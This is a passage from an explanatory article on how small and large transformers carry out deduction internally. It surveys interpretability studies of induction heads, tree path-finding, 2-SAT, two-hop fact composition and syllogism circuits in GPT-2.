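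This is an induction head, a kind of attention head that Nelson Elhage and others described in 2021. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If "Winograd" came after "Terry" earlier in a text, an induction head will raise the probability of "Winograd" the next time "Terry" appears. Here the head uses the same operation to get from A and "A>B" to B, which is modus ponens.

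After "A>B" the model writes a comma and needs a rule that starts with B (rule chaining). The first layer copies B onto the comma, and the second layer's head searches the stated rules for B. The head attends to the B at the start of "B>C", not the one at the end of "A>B", and copies it. Since the first layer has already brought B to the comma, the search presumably serves to check that the chain continues. If no rule started with B, the model would have to write an underscore.

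The model alternates between the two steps until it writes F. It then copies F, the last letter of the query, to the hyphen before the verdict, and the second layer's head checks whether F is among the conclusions in the chain. F is, so the model writes 1.

The model relies partly on fixed token positions. Every stated rule occupies three tokens and is followed by one more, so a new rule starts at every fourth token in every prompt. The model learns a separate vector for each position, and it can use these vectors to mark where a rule may start. Maltoni and Ferrara found a trace of such a mark. When they applied the logit lens at the first letter of a rule, the second-ranked token was a comma, and the search for the next rule also starts from a comma. Copying a letter "two places forward" also depends on position. If some prompts contained a bracket or an extra space, the first layer would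 copy the wrong token and the lookup would probably fail.

On 4,096 new puzzles, the second layer's head gave an average of 99.2 percent of its attention to the expected position in rule completion, and 99.8 percent in rule chaining. Maltoni and Ferrara also wanted to know which letters the head was matching. The logit lens can't read queries, keys or values directly, because a weight matrix $W$ has moved the information into different coordinates. They therefore factored the matrix as $W = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, where the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ shows how strongly $W$ transmits each direction. They kept the $k$ strongest directions and used

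$$W_k^{+} = V_k\, \Sigma_k^{-1}\, U_k^{\top}$$

to map each vector back into the residual stream's coordinates, where the logit lens applies. An exact inverse would recover everything that was in the residual stream, including whatever the head largely ignores. For rule completion, the expected letter had an average rank of 1.006 in the queries, 1.040 in the keys and 1.000 in the values, so it nearly always came first. The choice of $k$ is a weak point, since the keys needed a different cut-off from the queries and values and there is no automatic way to set it.

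This evidence is all observational, because Maltoni and Ferrara did not patch or ablate the heads. In a large model, a high share of attention would be weak evidence, because later components might ignore what the head copied. That is unlikely in this model, because information can move between positions only through attention and there are only two heads. At the ">", the first head attends to the letter just before it, so the conclusion has to arrive through the second.

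By Davies's test, the model seems to have a tacit modus ponens. The same head draws the conclusion for any letters and at any step in the chain. The test also requires invalid cases, and broken chains supply some of them. If the rules include A>B but none starts with B, a head that ignored the direction of implication would go from B back to A, but this model writes underscores. Nobody has found a state in the model that stands for modus ponens itself, but each stated rule is probably explicit, because the vector at the B of "A>B" holds both letters and the second layer reads it to draw the conclusion.

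Only about 20 percent of training runs converged within 250 epochs (passes through the training data), but 80 percent did with a larger network that had six layers, eight heads per layer, and MLPs. Maltoni and Ferrara examined several of the successful models and found much the same mechanism in each.

Partway through one training run, after 50 epochs, the model already wrote correct chains, but its verdict was right only 54.7 percent of the time because it had not yet learned the comparison with the query's last letter. Someone who scored only the verdicts would have concluded that this model could not deduce.

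### Deduction without written steps

A model that writes out its steps needs to make only one inference before it produces something it can read back. Maltoni and Ferrara failed to get a general solution when they trained models to give only the verdict, even with the larger network and a training set increased to about 150,000 examples. The network got nearly all of its training puzzles right but did about as well as guessing on new ones, so it had memorised the answers. Its six layers could in principle have handled a five-step chain at one step per layer.

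In an earlier version of the puzzles, a network with two layers, two heads and MLPs learned to give correct verdicts by counting the distinct letters. It was trained on 36,864 examples and didn't write any steps. Counting worked because every valid puzzle had a complete five-step chain, and every invalid one had an extra letter that broke the chain. For example, the implications C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F and D>E contain six different letters, and changing C>D to C>K makes seven. The researchers found no induction heads in the network and identified the counting method through further tests.

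All the network's correct answers come from this shortcut, but the shortcut does not match the form of the inference. For instance, changing A>B to B>A breaks the chain without adding a letter, so the network would presumably still answer 1.

Networks can learn to deduce without writing out steps, though. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) used Horn clauses, rules such as "A and B imply C" that have one or more premises and a single conclusion. Their rules had up to three premises, and the training proofs took up to six rounds of inference.

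In most language models, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so if B>C comes before A>B in the prompt, the model can't use the fact that B is provable from A when it processes B>C. Vompa and Tammet instead used a bidirectional prefix mask, which lets all the tokens of a puzzle attend to one another. They also paired puzzles with close copies that had the opposite answer, to weaken surface cues. In one of their datasets, the answer had a correlation of 0.34 with the number of distinct statements, a milder form of the cue that the letter-counting network used, and 0.42 with the number of rules. Pairing brought both correlations close to zero.

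The most important change was to train each network to produce two outputs for the same puzzle, the verdict alone and a written derivation. Neither output could attend to the other, so the network could not use the derivation to reach its verdict. The table gives percent accuracy on puzzles from a different random generator than the one used in training. "Direct" means the network gave only its verdict.

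| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | Written steps, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Written steps, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

With enough layers, a network can do without written steps on proofs no deeper than those in training, but writing them still helps on deeper proofs. Training on derivations was still necessary. Without it, direct accuracy on the shallower proofs was 65.6 percent with 8 layers, 53.9 percent with 16 and 61.6 percent with 32, so adding layers did not help. These results are compatible with the failure that Maltoni and Ferrara reported, since their verdict-only network was trained without derivations. Each token was also labeled as part of a fact, a premise or a conclusion, which helped the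 networks read the puzzle, much as fixed positions helped the two-layer model.

Vompa and Tammet consider two procedures their networks might have learned. Forward chaining applies the rules to the known facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats. If a layer can do one round, a proof of depth $\delta$ takes about $\delta$ layers. Alternatively, a network could combine the rules themselves. For example, one layer could combine A>B and B>C into A>C, and C>D and D>E into C>E. The next layer could then combine these two results into A>E. The length of the combined rules can double in each layer, so about $\log_2 \delta$ layers are enough. This works well when every rule has one premise, but with several premises the number of combinations grows too fast.

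A probe on the 8-layer network gave some support to both forward chaining and combining rules. When all rules had one premise, the answer became readable from the query's vector after roughly $\log_2 \delta$ layers, which fits with combining rules. With three premises per rule, it took about $\delta$ layers, which fits with forward chaining. In networks with more layers, intermediate conclusions also became easier to read at their own positions in the puzzle. Forward chaining would produce this, whereas a network that went straight from A>B and B>C to A>C would not need to mark B as proved. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network may learn more than one algorithm. Neither algorithm explains why it took 48 layers to stay within one percentage point of the written derivations at every depth up to six.

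It is an open question whether these networks contain a tacit modus ponens, since a probe does not show what information the network uses. If a network did combine A>B and B>C into A>C, it would contain a conditional that nobody had stated. But A>C would still be a particular conditional, and the rule of inference would lie in whatever mechanism combined the first two.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

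*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about how a network can make several inferences before it writes anything. It studies a model trained to find paths through trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes, and every node except the root has one parent and at most two children. The prompt lists the 15 edges, each as a parent followed by its child, then gives the goal (a node without children) and the root. The model has to write the path from root to goal. It has six layers with one head each, and after training on 150,000 trees it found the correct path in 99.7 percent of 15,000 new ones.

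In one example tree, the path from root 4 to goal 9 is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9, and node 4 has a second child, 13. Which child leads to 9 depends on edges further down the tree. Looking up what comes after 4, as the two-layer model would, gives both 8 and 13. Going up from 9 is simpler because each node has only one parent.

The first layer copies the parent in each edge onto the child, so the vector at the 9 of "5→9" also contains 5. It also copies the goal, 9, to the last position of the prompt. At that position, the head in the second layer finds an edge that ends in 9 and copies 5, the head in the third finds one that ends in 5 and copies 2, and the next two copy 8 and 4. Since 4 is the root and the path from it to the goal goes through 8, the model outputs 8. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. They work like induction heads in reverse, going from 9 to 5 in "5→9" instead of from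 5 to 9. Logicians and programmers call this procedure backward chaining, which proves Q by finding a rule that concludes Q and then trying to prove the rule's condition.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a form of patching that exchanges activations which ought to be interchangeable if a hypothesis is correct. If the third layer's head writes only the node two steps above the goal, its output in one tree can replace its output in any other tree that has the same node in that place. The measure of success is

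$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}},$$

where $L$ is the average prediction error of the network with exchanged activations, of a model that gives every token the same score, and of the intact network. The result was close to 1 for paths of up to five steps, the most that layers two to six can climb. This is stronger evidence than a share of attention, because it comes from changing the network and seeing that the change makes no difference when it shouldn't.

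A deduction head's step resembles a fallacy when read as an inference. From "5→9" and 9 it gets 5, which has the form "if P then Q; Q; so P". The step is sound in a tree because 9 has no other parent, so any path to 9 must go through 5. The heads do not appear to check that a node has only one parent, and training never required them to. The network has a tacit rule for finding any node's parent, which is valid for trees. It would need something more to apply the rule to arbitrary implications, where B may follow from A or from C.

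It also has several copies of this rule. Each layer has its own weights, so different heads find the goal's parent and grandparent. Disabling the third layer's head should disrupt the second step of every search but leave the first intact. In Davies's terms, all the first steps have a common cause, and all the second steps have a separate one. The two-layer model needs only one head because each letter it writes becomes part of its input and goes through the same head again.

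A network can also reuse a mechanism without writing anything if its designer makes it run the same layer repeatedly. Vompa and Tammet tested this with the Universal Transformer, an existing design, by running one layer eight times. With MLPs, it scored 95.9 percent on the shallower proofs from the second generator, compared with 89.1 percent for eight separate layers. Without MLPs, the two designs scored about the same.

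### When the path is too long for the layers

A path in a 16-node tree can have 15 steps, too many for five deduction heads to climb. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network also searches from other nodes at the same time, using what they call register tokens, such as commas, or numbers that the first layer has already copied elsewhere. For example, the last position might hold the path G, C, B, which starts from the goal, while a register token holds B, E, A. Both paths include B, so the network can join them to get from G to A. Joining paths is much like combining two rules into one.

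The partial path at each register token usually starts from the same node in every tree. The path at position 36, for instance, mostly starts from node 6, unless 6 has no children or has not yet appeared in the list. The model computes these paths before it reaches the goal in the prompt, so their starting points can't depend on the goal. After the fourth layer, a probe could read the partial paths from the register tokens with an F1 score of 92.82 out of 100 (F1 reflects both missed and false detections). Brinkmann and colleagues then replaced the vectors at these positions with vectors from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, hardly any at five steps, and a substantial effect beyond that.

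The last two layers also apply a heuristic. They raise the score of any child of the current node that has children of its own. Passing over childless nodes is good reasoning, because a childless node can't be on the way to anything else. But the heuristic ignores the goal, so it can't distinguish between two children that both have children. It works fairly often on long paths because long, thin trees have few branches. A correct answer about a distant goal could therefore come from joined paths, the heuristic, or both, and disrupting one of them might not change the answer.

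Maltoni and Ferrara repeated the experiment with the original code and made three changes. The code computed accuracy token by token, although the original paper describes matching complete paths. The program that generated the trees attached the side branches in numerical order, so every child in those branches had a higher number than its parent. The original model also used different tokens for the same node as a parent and as a child, which turned out to be unnecessary. After these changes, the model reached 99.9 percent accuracy on complete paths. Maltoni and Ferrara confirmed the backward search, but how the network joins its partial paths remains unexplained.

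The numbering did matter in a variant where the network only had to classify whether the goal could be reached from the root. The researchers created the negative cases by removing one edge from the path. A six-layer network trained only on the yes-or-no answers scored between 80 and 90 percent with the original numbering and between 50 and 60 percent with unbiased numbering. As with the letter counting, the network had found a cue in the data that made it look as if it had learned to deduce without intermediate steps.

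It is less obvious why training on complete paths works. The paths run from root to goal, so they don't show the network the backward search it has to make. Maltoni and Ferrara found that early in training the network was much better at the last nodes of a path, which are close to the goal and need only a short search, and that it learned the earlier nodes later. Unlike a single verdict, a complete path seems to give the network a series of exercises of increasing difficulty.

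Writing out the steps helps directly when the path runs upwards, from goal to root. The same two-layer architecture that learned the implication puzzles reached 99.7 percent on this version after two epochs, compared with 54 percent after 50 epochs on the original task. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows theoretically that even a one-layer transformer can learn the root-to-goal task if it first writes out the path from goal to root and then reverses it. The model has to recognise the root as the point where it reverses direction.

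### Trying assignments instead of following rules

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. Each puzzle has ten clauses, such as "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or not $x_2$". The question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

Chains of implications can solve this problem. "$x_0$ or $x_1$" means both "if not $x_0$, then $x_1$" and "if not $x_1$, then $x_0$", so each clause amounts to two stated rules. The clauses have no solution exactly when, for some variable, assuming it is true implies that it is false, and assuming it is false implies that it is true. For example, the four clauses "$x_0$ or $x_1$", "$x_0$ or not $x_1$", "not $x_0$ or $x_1$" and "not $x_0$ or not $x_1$" have no solution. If $x_0$ is false, the first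 makes $x_1$ true, and the second then makes $x_0$ true. If $x_0$ is true, the third makes $x_1$ true, and the fourth then makes $x_0$ false. A network with induction heads could search for such a contradiction.

This network's first layer identifies the clauses, that is, which pairs of terms belong together. In the second layer, 34 hidden units of the MLP test the clauses against particular assignments of true and false. The network outputs "satisfiable" if at least one of these tests succeeds. Since there are at most five variables, there are only $2^5 = 32$ assignments, and the network can test them all at once. Its accuracy was 99.76 percent. With 20 variables, as many as there are letters in the implication puzzles, there would be over a million assignments, and a network of this size would need another method.

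Palumbo and colleagues also proposed a standard for judging such descriptions. Let $z_i$ be the network's activations after its $i$-th part, $h_i$ the corresponding step in the description, and $\alpha_i$ a translation from activations into symbols, such as a list of clauses. For each part, they require that

$$\Pr\left[\alpha_i(z_i) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(z_{i-1}))\right] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

On nearly all inputs, applying the described step to the translated state must give what the network arrives at. The answer must also stay the same when each part of the network is replaced with the described step, translated back into activations. Both requirements also apply to everything from the input up to a given point, because small errors in successive steps can add up. Interchange interventions compare only final answers, so they can miss a description that gets the intermediate states wrong.

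The account of the individual hidden units meets this standard less well. Attention patterns were not enough to explain the second layer, so Palumbo and colleagues fitted decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, to predict what its units do. They report that their descriptions of the units disagreed with the network on 18.2 and 30.9 percent of the test formulas. The network fairly clearly tries assignments, but exactly what each unit tests is less clear.

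Given only verdicts to learn from, the network learned to try every assignment. In the implication puzzles, the same kind of training had led only to memorising or shortcuts. This network had 1.2 million training formulas and a problem small enough to solve by brute force. Its method is not a shortcut, because trying every assignment, as a student does with a truth table, always gives the right answer for five variables.

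But this procedure does not use modus ponens in either its explicit or its tacit form. The network represents the clauses, which are equivalent to stated rules, yet no step takes "if not $x_0$, then $x_1$" together with "not $x_0$" and concludes $x_1$. A researcher who looked for a head that goes from condition to conclusion would not find one, but would be wrong to infer that the network was relying on surface cues.

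## Two-step inference from facts stored in the weights

A language model may complete "Barack's wife's birth year is" with "1964" although the prompt doesn't state that Barack's wife is Michelle or that Michelle was born in 1964. The model's weights have to supply both facts and whatever rule joins them. Unlike the small networks that deduce from stated premises, the model cannot find either fact by attending to the right place in the prompt.

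### Composition arrives long after memorisation

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity had 20 relations to other entities chosen at random, which makes 40,000 atomic facts of the type "Barack's wife is Michelle". Training also included two-step conclusions, all of which follow from one composition rule:

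$$(h, r_1, b) \wedge (b, r_2, t) \Rightarrow (h, r_1, r_2, t).$$

In the example, $h$ is Barack, $r_1$ is "wife", the bridge entity $b$ is Michelle, $r_2$ is "birth year" and $t$ is 1964. The rule holds for all entities and relations, and the networks were not given it. A two-step question consisted of the three tokens $h$, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the network had to output $t$ immediately.

Training included some two-step conclusions drawn from 95 percent of the atomic facts (the combined facts). The other 5 percent (the isolated facts) appeared only on their own. A network with a general composition rule should be able to draw two-step conclusions from both kinds.

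In the main run, after about 14,000 steps, an eight-layer network got over 99 percent of its training examples correct. Up to then it had never scored above 9.2 percent on new conclusions from combined facts, so it had mostly memorised. Wang and colleagues kept training, and after roughly 50 times as many steps its score on these conclusions was close to 100 percent. Researchers call such a late jump grokking. On conclusions from isolated facts, the network made no progress even after two million steps.

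The delay depended on how many two-step conclusions the training data contained for each atomic fact, and hardly at all on the total amount of data. With 18 conclusions per fact, the score on new conclusions reached 96.7 percent before the network had finished fitting its training examples. So a network can learn composition without a long delay if the training data contain enough two-step conclusions per fact.

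### The path through the bridge entity

To see what had changed inside the network, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and a form of causal tracing that replaces one token instead of adding noise. After grokking, the layer 5 vector at "wife" contains Michelle, while the one at "birth year" still contains the relation. The layers above combine the two to produce 1964.

When the network had only memorised its examples, the logit lens already showed the bridge entity at layer 5, but changing the vector rarely changed the answer. The vector's influence on the answer grew during grokking. Wang and colleagues infer that the network first associated "Barack, wife, birth year" directly with 1964 and learned the second step later.

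They explain the switch by how much each solution has to store. With 7.2 conclusions per combined fact, memorising means storing about 273,600 conclusions on top of the 40,000 atomic facts. The path through the bridge entity needs every atomic fact in the lower layers and, in the upper layers, a second copy of those used as second steps, which makes at most 80,000 items. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that stores less. A stronger penalty made the jump come sooner, as expected if this explanation is right.

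Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the path with a stricter kind of patching. Their questions use invented symbols, but an equivalent example with real names would take the layer 5 vector at "wife" in "Barack, wife, birth year" and insert it at "author" in "Hamlet, author, birthplace". The patch succeeds only if the network then outputs Chicago, Michelle's birthplace, which is the answer to neither question. It succeeded mainly at the first relation in the middle layers, and almost never before the network had learned to answer new questions.

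This is the kind of evidence Davies's test requires. A single process in the upper layers applies whichever relation the prompt contains to whichever entity it receives. The network therefore seems to have a tacit composition rule, at least for combined facts.

### Why comparison generalises further

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure on isolated facts to where the network stores them. The lower layers hold every atomic fact, because the network has to recall each one on its own. The upper layers hold only the facts that served as second steps in training. If Michelle's birth year is an isolated fact, the network still gets from Barack to Michelle, but the upper layers, which carry out the second step, don't store the year.

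Ye and colleagues narrowed this down by testing questions that mixed the two kinds of fact. With enough training, their network could answer questions that started with an isolated fact and continued with a combined one, but never the reverse. They also removed some facts from the second step of every training example but kept them in the first. The network then failed on exactly the questions that needed those facts in the second step.

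A second task in Wang and colleagues' study had a different outcome. The networks learned the attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to compare two of them. For each attribute $a$ with values $v_1$ and $v_2$, one of the rules is

$$(e_1, a, v_1) \wedge (e_2, a, v_2) \wedge v_1 < v_2 \Rightarrow (a, e_1, e_2, a_{<}),$$

where $a_{<}$ would be "younger" if the attribute is age. Two similar rules cover "equal" and "greater". After a long delay, the network answered correctly for isolated facts too. Neither lookup depends on the result of the other, so the lower layers can retrieve both values in parallel and the upper layers can compare them. Each fact needs only one copy, and the network retrieves isolated facts in the same way as combined ones.

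The comparison may be less general than this success suggests. Each attribute has 20 possible values, which makes 400 ordered pairs, and the upper layers could store a table of the results. The model would then use one mechanism for all entities, but it would look up each result instead of computing it.

In a harder version, Wang and colleagues withheld some entities' values and gave the network only comparisons between those entities and others. To prove that one such entity is younger than another, a person would have to use the transitivity of "younger than". The network answered 99.3 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. It had inferred most of the missing values during training and compared them as usual, instead of chaining the comparisons it was given.

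Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing network also had separate copies of one rule in several layers, which did no harm because every copy could read any edge from the prompt. When the facts are stored in the weights, however, each copy of the lookup needs its own copy of the facts, so longer chains require more resources. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found that the number of layers required grows linearly with the number of steps, while the amount of training data required grows exponentially.

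### A missing rule or a missing fact

The network might fail on isolated facts because its rule is not general, or because it cannot supply the rule with the second fact. In the second case the rule might still be general enough, just as a person who has forgotten Michelle's birth year can still reason.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that networks can fail two-step questions because a needed fact is missing from their upper layers. When a network recalls "Michelle, birth year" on its own, the lower layers find 1964 by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert the result into an output. Recalling isolated facts therefore never trains the upper layers to retrieve facts. Zhang and colleagues trained them to do so by feeding isolated facts directly into the upper layers as internal vectors, with no two-step examples. Accuracy on the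 failed questions rose substantially.

Another remedy is to use the same weights twice. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers share their weights with the first four, and the network slowly learned to combine isolated facts. In Zhang and colleagues' version, accuracy reached 97 percent when only the second fact was isolated and 84 percent when both were. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, accuracy was 79 and 66 percent, respectively.

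Wang and colleagues blamed the failure on the standard design, which prevents layers from sharing what they store. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, show that the standard design can succeed with different training data. They repeated every atomic fact with a placeholder token in front, which moved its relation to the position of the second relation in a two-step question. A standard network then learned to combine isolated facts in a world of 200 entities. When only some of the isolated facts appeared in this format, the network generalised only partially, as expected if each fact needs a second copy. The combined facts also had to appear in this format, and the network still needed two-step examples to learn from.

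The missing-fact explanation doesn't account for every failure. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to networks with shared layers that had already learned composition. The networks could use a new fact in the first step almost at once. When the new fact was needed in the second step, they found the right bridge entity but then failed, even though sharing layers should have made the fact available to both steps. Their composition rule seems to be tied to the facts they learned it with, at least until they get more training.

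### An intermediate answer is not the rule

Researchers can find an intermediate answer inside a network without finding the rule that links the steps. "Michelle" is a conclusion from one fact and a premise for the next inference, but a network may represent it without ever looking up her birth year and returning the result.

In Ye and colleagues' network, for example, the logit lens recovered the bridge entity in 92.1 percent of cases when the first step was a combined fact, even while the network was still memorising and could answer hardly any new two-step questions. After the network had learned to answer them, the figure was 98.8 percent. The difference is small because "Barack, wife" is also the complete prompt for an atomic fact. Later tokens cannot affect earlier positions in these networks, so the vector at "wife" is the same whether or not "birth year" follows, and training on the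 atomic fact is enough to make Michelle readable there.

The consistency of the network's representation of each bridge entity changed more. For example, Michelle is both Barack's wife and Craig's sister. At first, the network produced rather different vectors for her from "Barack's wife" and "Craig's sister", but they became more alike as accuracy improved. Ye and colleagues consider this consistency necessary for composition but not sufficient. In larger networks and on three-step questions, the vectors became consistent well before the answers became correct.

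A network can also answer two-step questions correctly without a readable bridge entity in its middle layers. He et al. found this after adding training examples in which isolated facts came second. Given the limits of the logit lens, this result alone doesn't show that the network skipped the first step. But the network also failed to combine newly taught facts with old ones, which makes it more likely that it had learned something narrower than composition.

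### What changes when the network writes its steps

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) compared networks that output only an answer with networks that first wrote a chain of thought. The four tasks were to pick the entity with the highest or lowest value (comparison), to sort entities by value, to follow a chain of relations, and to find the one entity that meets several conditions (intersection). The test questions were all about entities that had appeared in training only in atomic facts. The table gives causal tracing results, as well as percent accuracy on questions with three entities (comparison and sorting) or two relations or conditions (the other tasks).

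| Task | Answer only | With written steps | Trace, answer only | Trace, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 91 | 96 | concentrated in layers 1 to 7 of 12 | no clear pattern |
| Sorting | 18 | 92 | concentrated in layers 1 to 7 of 12 | no clear pattern |
| Composition | 0 | 100 | not reported, as the network fails | step by step, in middle and upper layers |
| Intersection | 0 | 1 | not reported | not reported |

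Written steps matter most for composition. Once the network has written "Michelle", the bridge entity re-enters at the first layer, and the network can presumably use the lower layers' complete store of facts for the second step. The trace does not directly confirm this, because the important states it identifies are in higher layers.

The traces for comparison and sorting suggest that a network without written steps relies on particular states in its earlier layers. The sorting trace is weaker evidence of a working method because the network sorted poorly. When the network writes the values first, no single state stands out, but it may still have a rule. Each value is then available in both the text and the weights, so the network may be able to replace one that an experimenter disturbs. Midway through training, networks on both tasks also gave many correct answers after writing incorrect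 steps, so their answers did not always depend on those steps at that stage.

The gap between getting the intermediate answers right and making the final inference is widest for intersection. In one format, the networks first listed all the entities that met each condition. On two-condition questions these lists were always correct, but the networks then named the one entity common to both lists only 1 percent of the time.

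### From Dallas to Austin in a deployed model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To find out how, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a replacement for the model's MLPs. The replacement has 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and the researchers traced which features activated which others. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin".

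Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital led it to give answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

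So the model does use the intermediate answer. The swap also shows that whatever handles the second step can accept more than one state. But the swap changes a premise and leaves the rule unchanged, much as patching "A implies C" over "A implies B" does. The mechanism could be specific to capitals. To show a general composition rule, the same mechanism would also have to link other relations, such as spouses and birth years. Some swaps worked only with a stronger intervention, and these involved places that were not US states, so the mechanism may depend partly on its subject matter.

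The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that operates alongside the two steps. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their examples come from these successes. *ADAG* (2026) describes very similar state-then-capital circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, so the finding isn't unique to Claude.

Large models have some of the same difficulties as the small ones. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts that they had learned in fine-tuning, but could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) had models answer questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, without written reasoning.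 GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent, but no model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

Greenblatt also put the facts for each step into the prompt as tables. With the question and tables repeated, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly and over 75 percent of the four-step ones. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in retrieving facts from the weights at the right moment, though the tables also make the task easier by reducing each step to matching a string.

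## Syllogisms in GPT-2 and larger models

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises that share a term, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are mortal." The shared term, "humans", is called the middle term and does not appear in the conclusion. Logicians call this form Barbara. It relies on transitivity, which means that if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C. Both premises are in the prompt, so a model can complete the syllogism without retrieving either from its weights.

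In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Syllogistic Reasoning in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for the circuit that completes such syllogisms in GPT-2 Medium. (The 2025 version is titled *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*.) They chose this model because it did over five times as well on the task as GPT-2 Small. It has 345 million parameters and 384 attention heads, and it learned from ordinary text, not logic puzzles.

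### A choice between two letters

The prompt is "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with three letters drawn at random from the alphabet. The measure is the logit difference between the last term and the middle term,

$$\delta = \text{logit}(C) - \text{logit}(B),$$

and an answer counts as correct if $\delta$ is positive. GPT-2 Medium gets 67 percent of these prompts right, where a coin toss would get 50.

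But B is also a valid completion, because "all A are B" repeats the first premise. A positive $\delta$ therefore shows only that the model ranks a new conclusion above a repeated premise, not that it can distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

Kim and colleagues corrupted the prompt in two ways. Middle-term corruption replaces the second B with a new letter, which gives "All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are". The premises no longer share a term, so C doesn't follow and B is the right answer. Patching clean activations into this run locates the parts of the network that register the link between the premises.

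All-term corruption replaces every letter, for example with "All E are F. All F are G. Therefore, all E are", but the experimenter still compares the scores of C and B. Patching then locates the heads that carry particular letters to the end of the prompt. Restoring a head that copies C raises $\delta$, and restoring one that copies B lowers it. This patching gives no information about how the model handles the syllogism's form, because the original and corrupted prompts are valid syllogisms of the same form.

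### How C overtakes B

The model initially favors B. The prompt ends in "A are", and the first premise contains the same two words followed by B. Heads 9.9, 11.1 and 12.1 (the first number is the layer) attend from the last position to that B and copy it. They work like induction heads that match two tokens instead of one, and Kim and colleagues call this stage long induction.

Other heads detect that B occurs twice. At the second B, four induction heads in layers 5 to 7 attend to the token just after the first B, which probably holds a copy of B from an earlier layer. Head 11.10 then acts at C, the first position that has access to both complete premises. It attends most to the second B, but with only 15 percent of its attention on average.

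To find out what head 11.10 does with B, Kim and colleagues multiplied its weights by the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores:

$$M = W_E\, W_V\, W_O\, W_U.$$

Each entry of $M$ estimates how much attending to one token changes the score of another. For the 26 letters, the diagonal entries are strongly negative, so attending to a letter lowers that letter's score. Kim and colleagues call head 11.10 the m-suppression head, where "m" stands for the middle term.

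Heads 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12 then attend from the last position to C and copy it, while head 19.1 attends to A and the second B and pushes the prediction away from B. At the last position, influence favouring B appears from about layer 10 and influence favouring C from about layer 14. Kim and colleagues describe the whole circuit as an error-correction mechanism. They used path patching to establish that the induction heads feed head 11.10. The link from head 11.10 to the later heads is more of an inference, based on where those heads attend.

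### Removing the circuit and keeping only the circuit

Kim and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing head outputs with their averages. The logit difference fell as they removed the circuit's heads one after another, starting from the last layer. When they kept only the circuit and averaged all other heads, the original performance returned in full. Both results held when numbers replaced the letters and when "Each A is B" replaced "All A are B".

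They count a circuit as necessary if removing it lowers performance, which is a weaker standard than destroying the behaviour. The sufficiency result also needs some caution, because averaging the other heads can give a circuit help it doesn't have in the intact model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found this effect in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which studied the GPT-2 Small circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. That circuit is supposed to remove whichever name occurs twice, so the researchers tried prompts that repeat both names. In one, John and Mary go to a store, Mary is happy, and the model has to name the person to whom John gives a drink. The logit difference in favour of Mary was 2.1 for the intact model and 2.7 for the circuit alone.

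The circuit did better than the model because of the averaging. Its repetition-detecting heads could still receive information about the second "John" but not about the second "Mary", so the test in effect supplied the name to suppress. In Barbara, the middle term always occupies the same two positions, and averages over such prompts could contain a similar hint.

### True and false everyday premises

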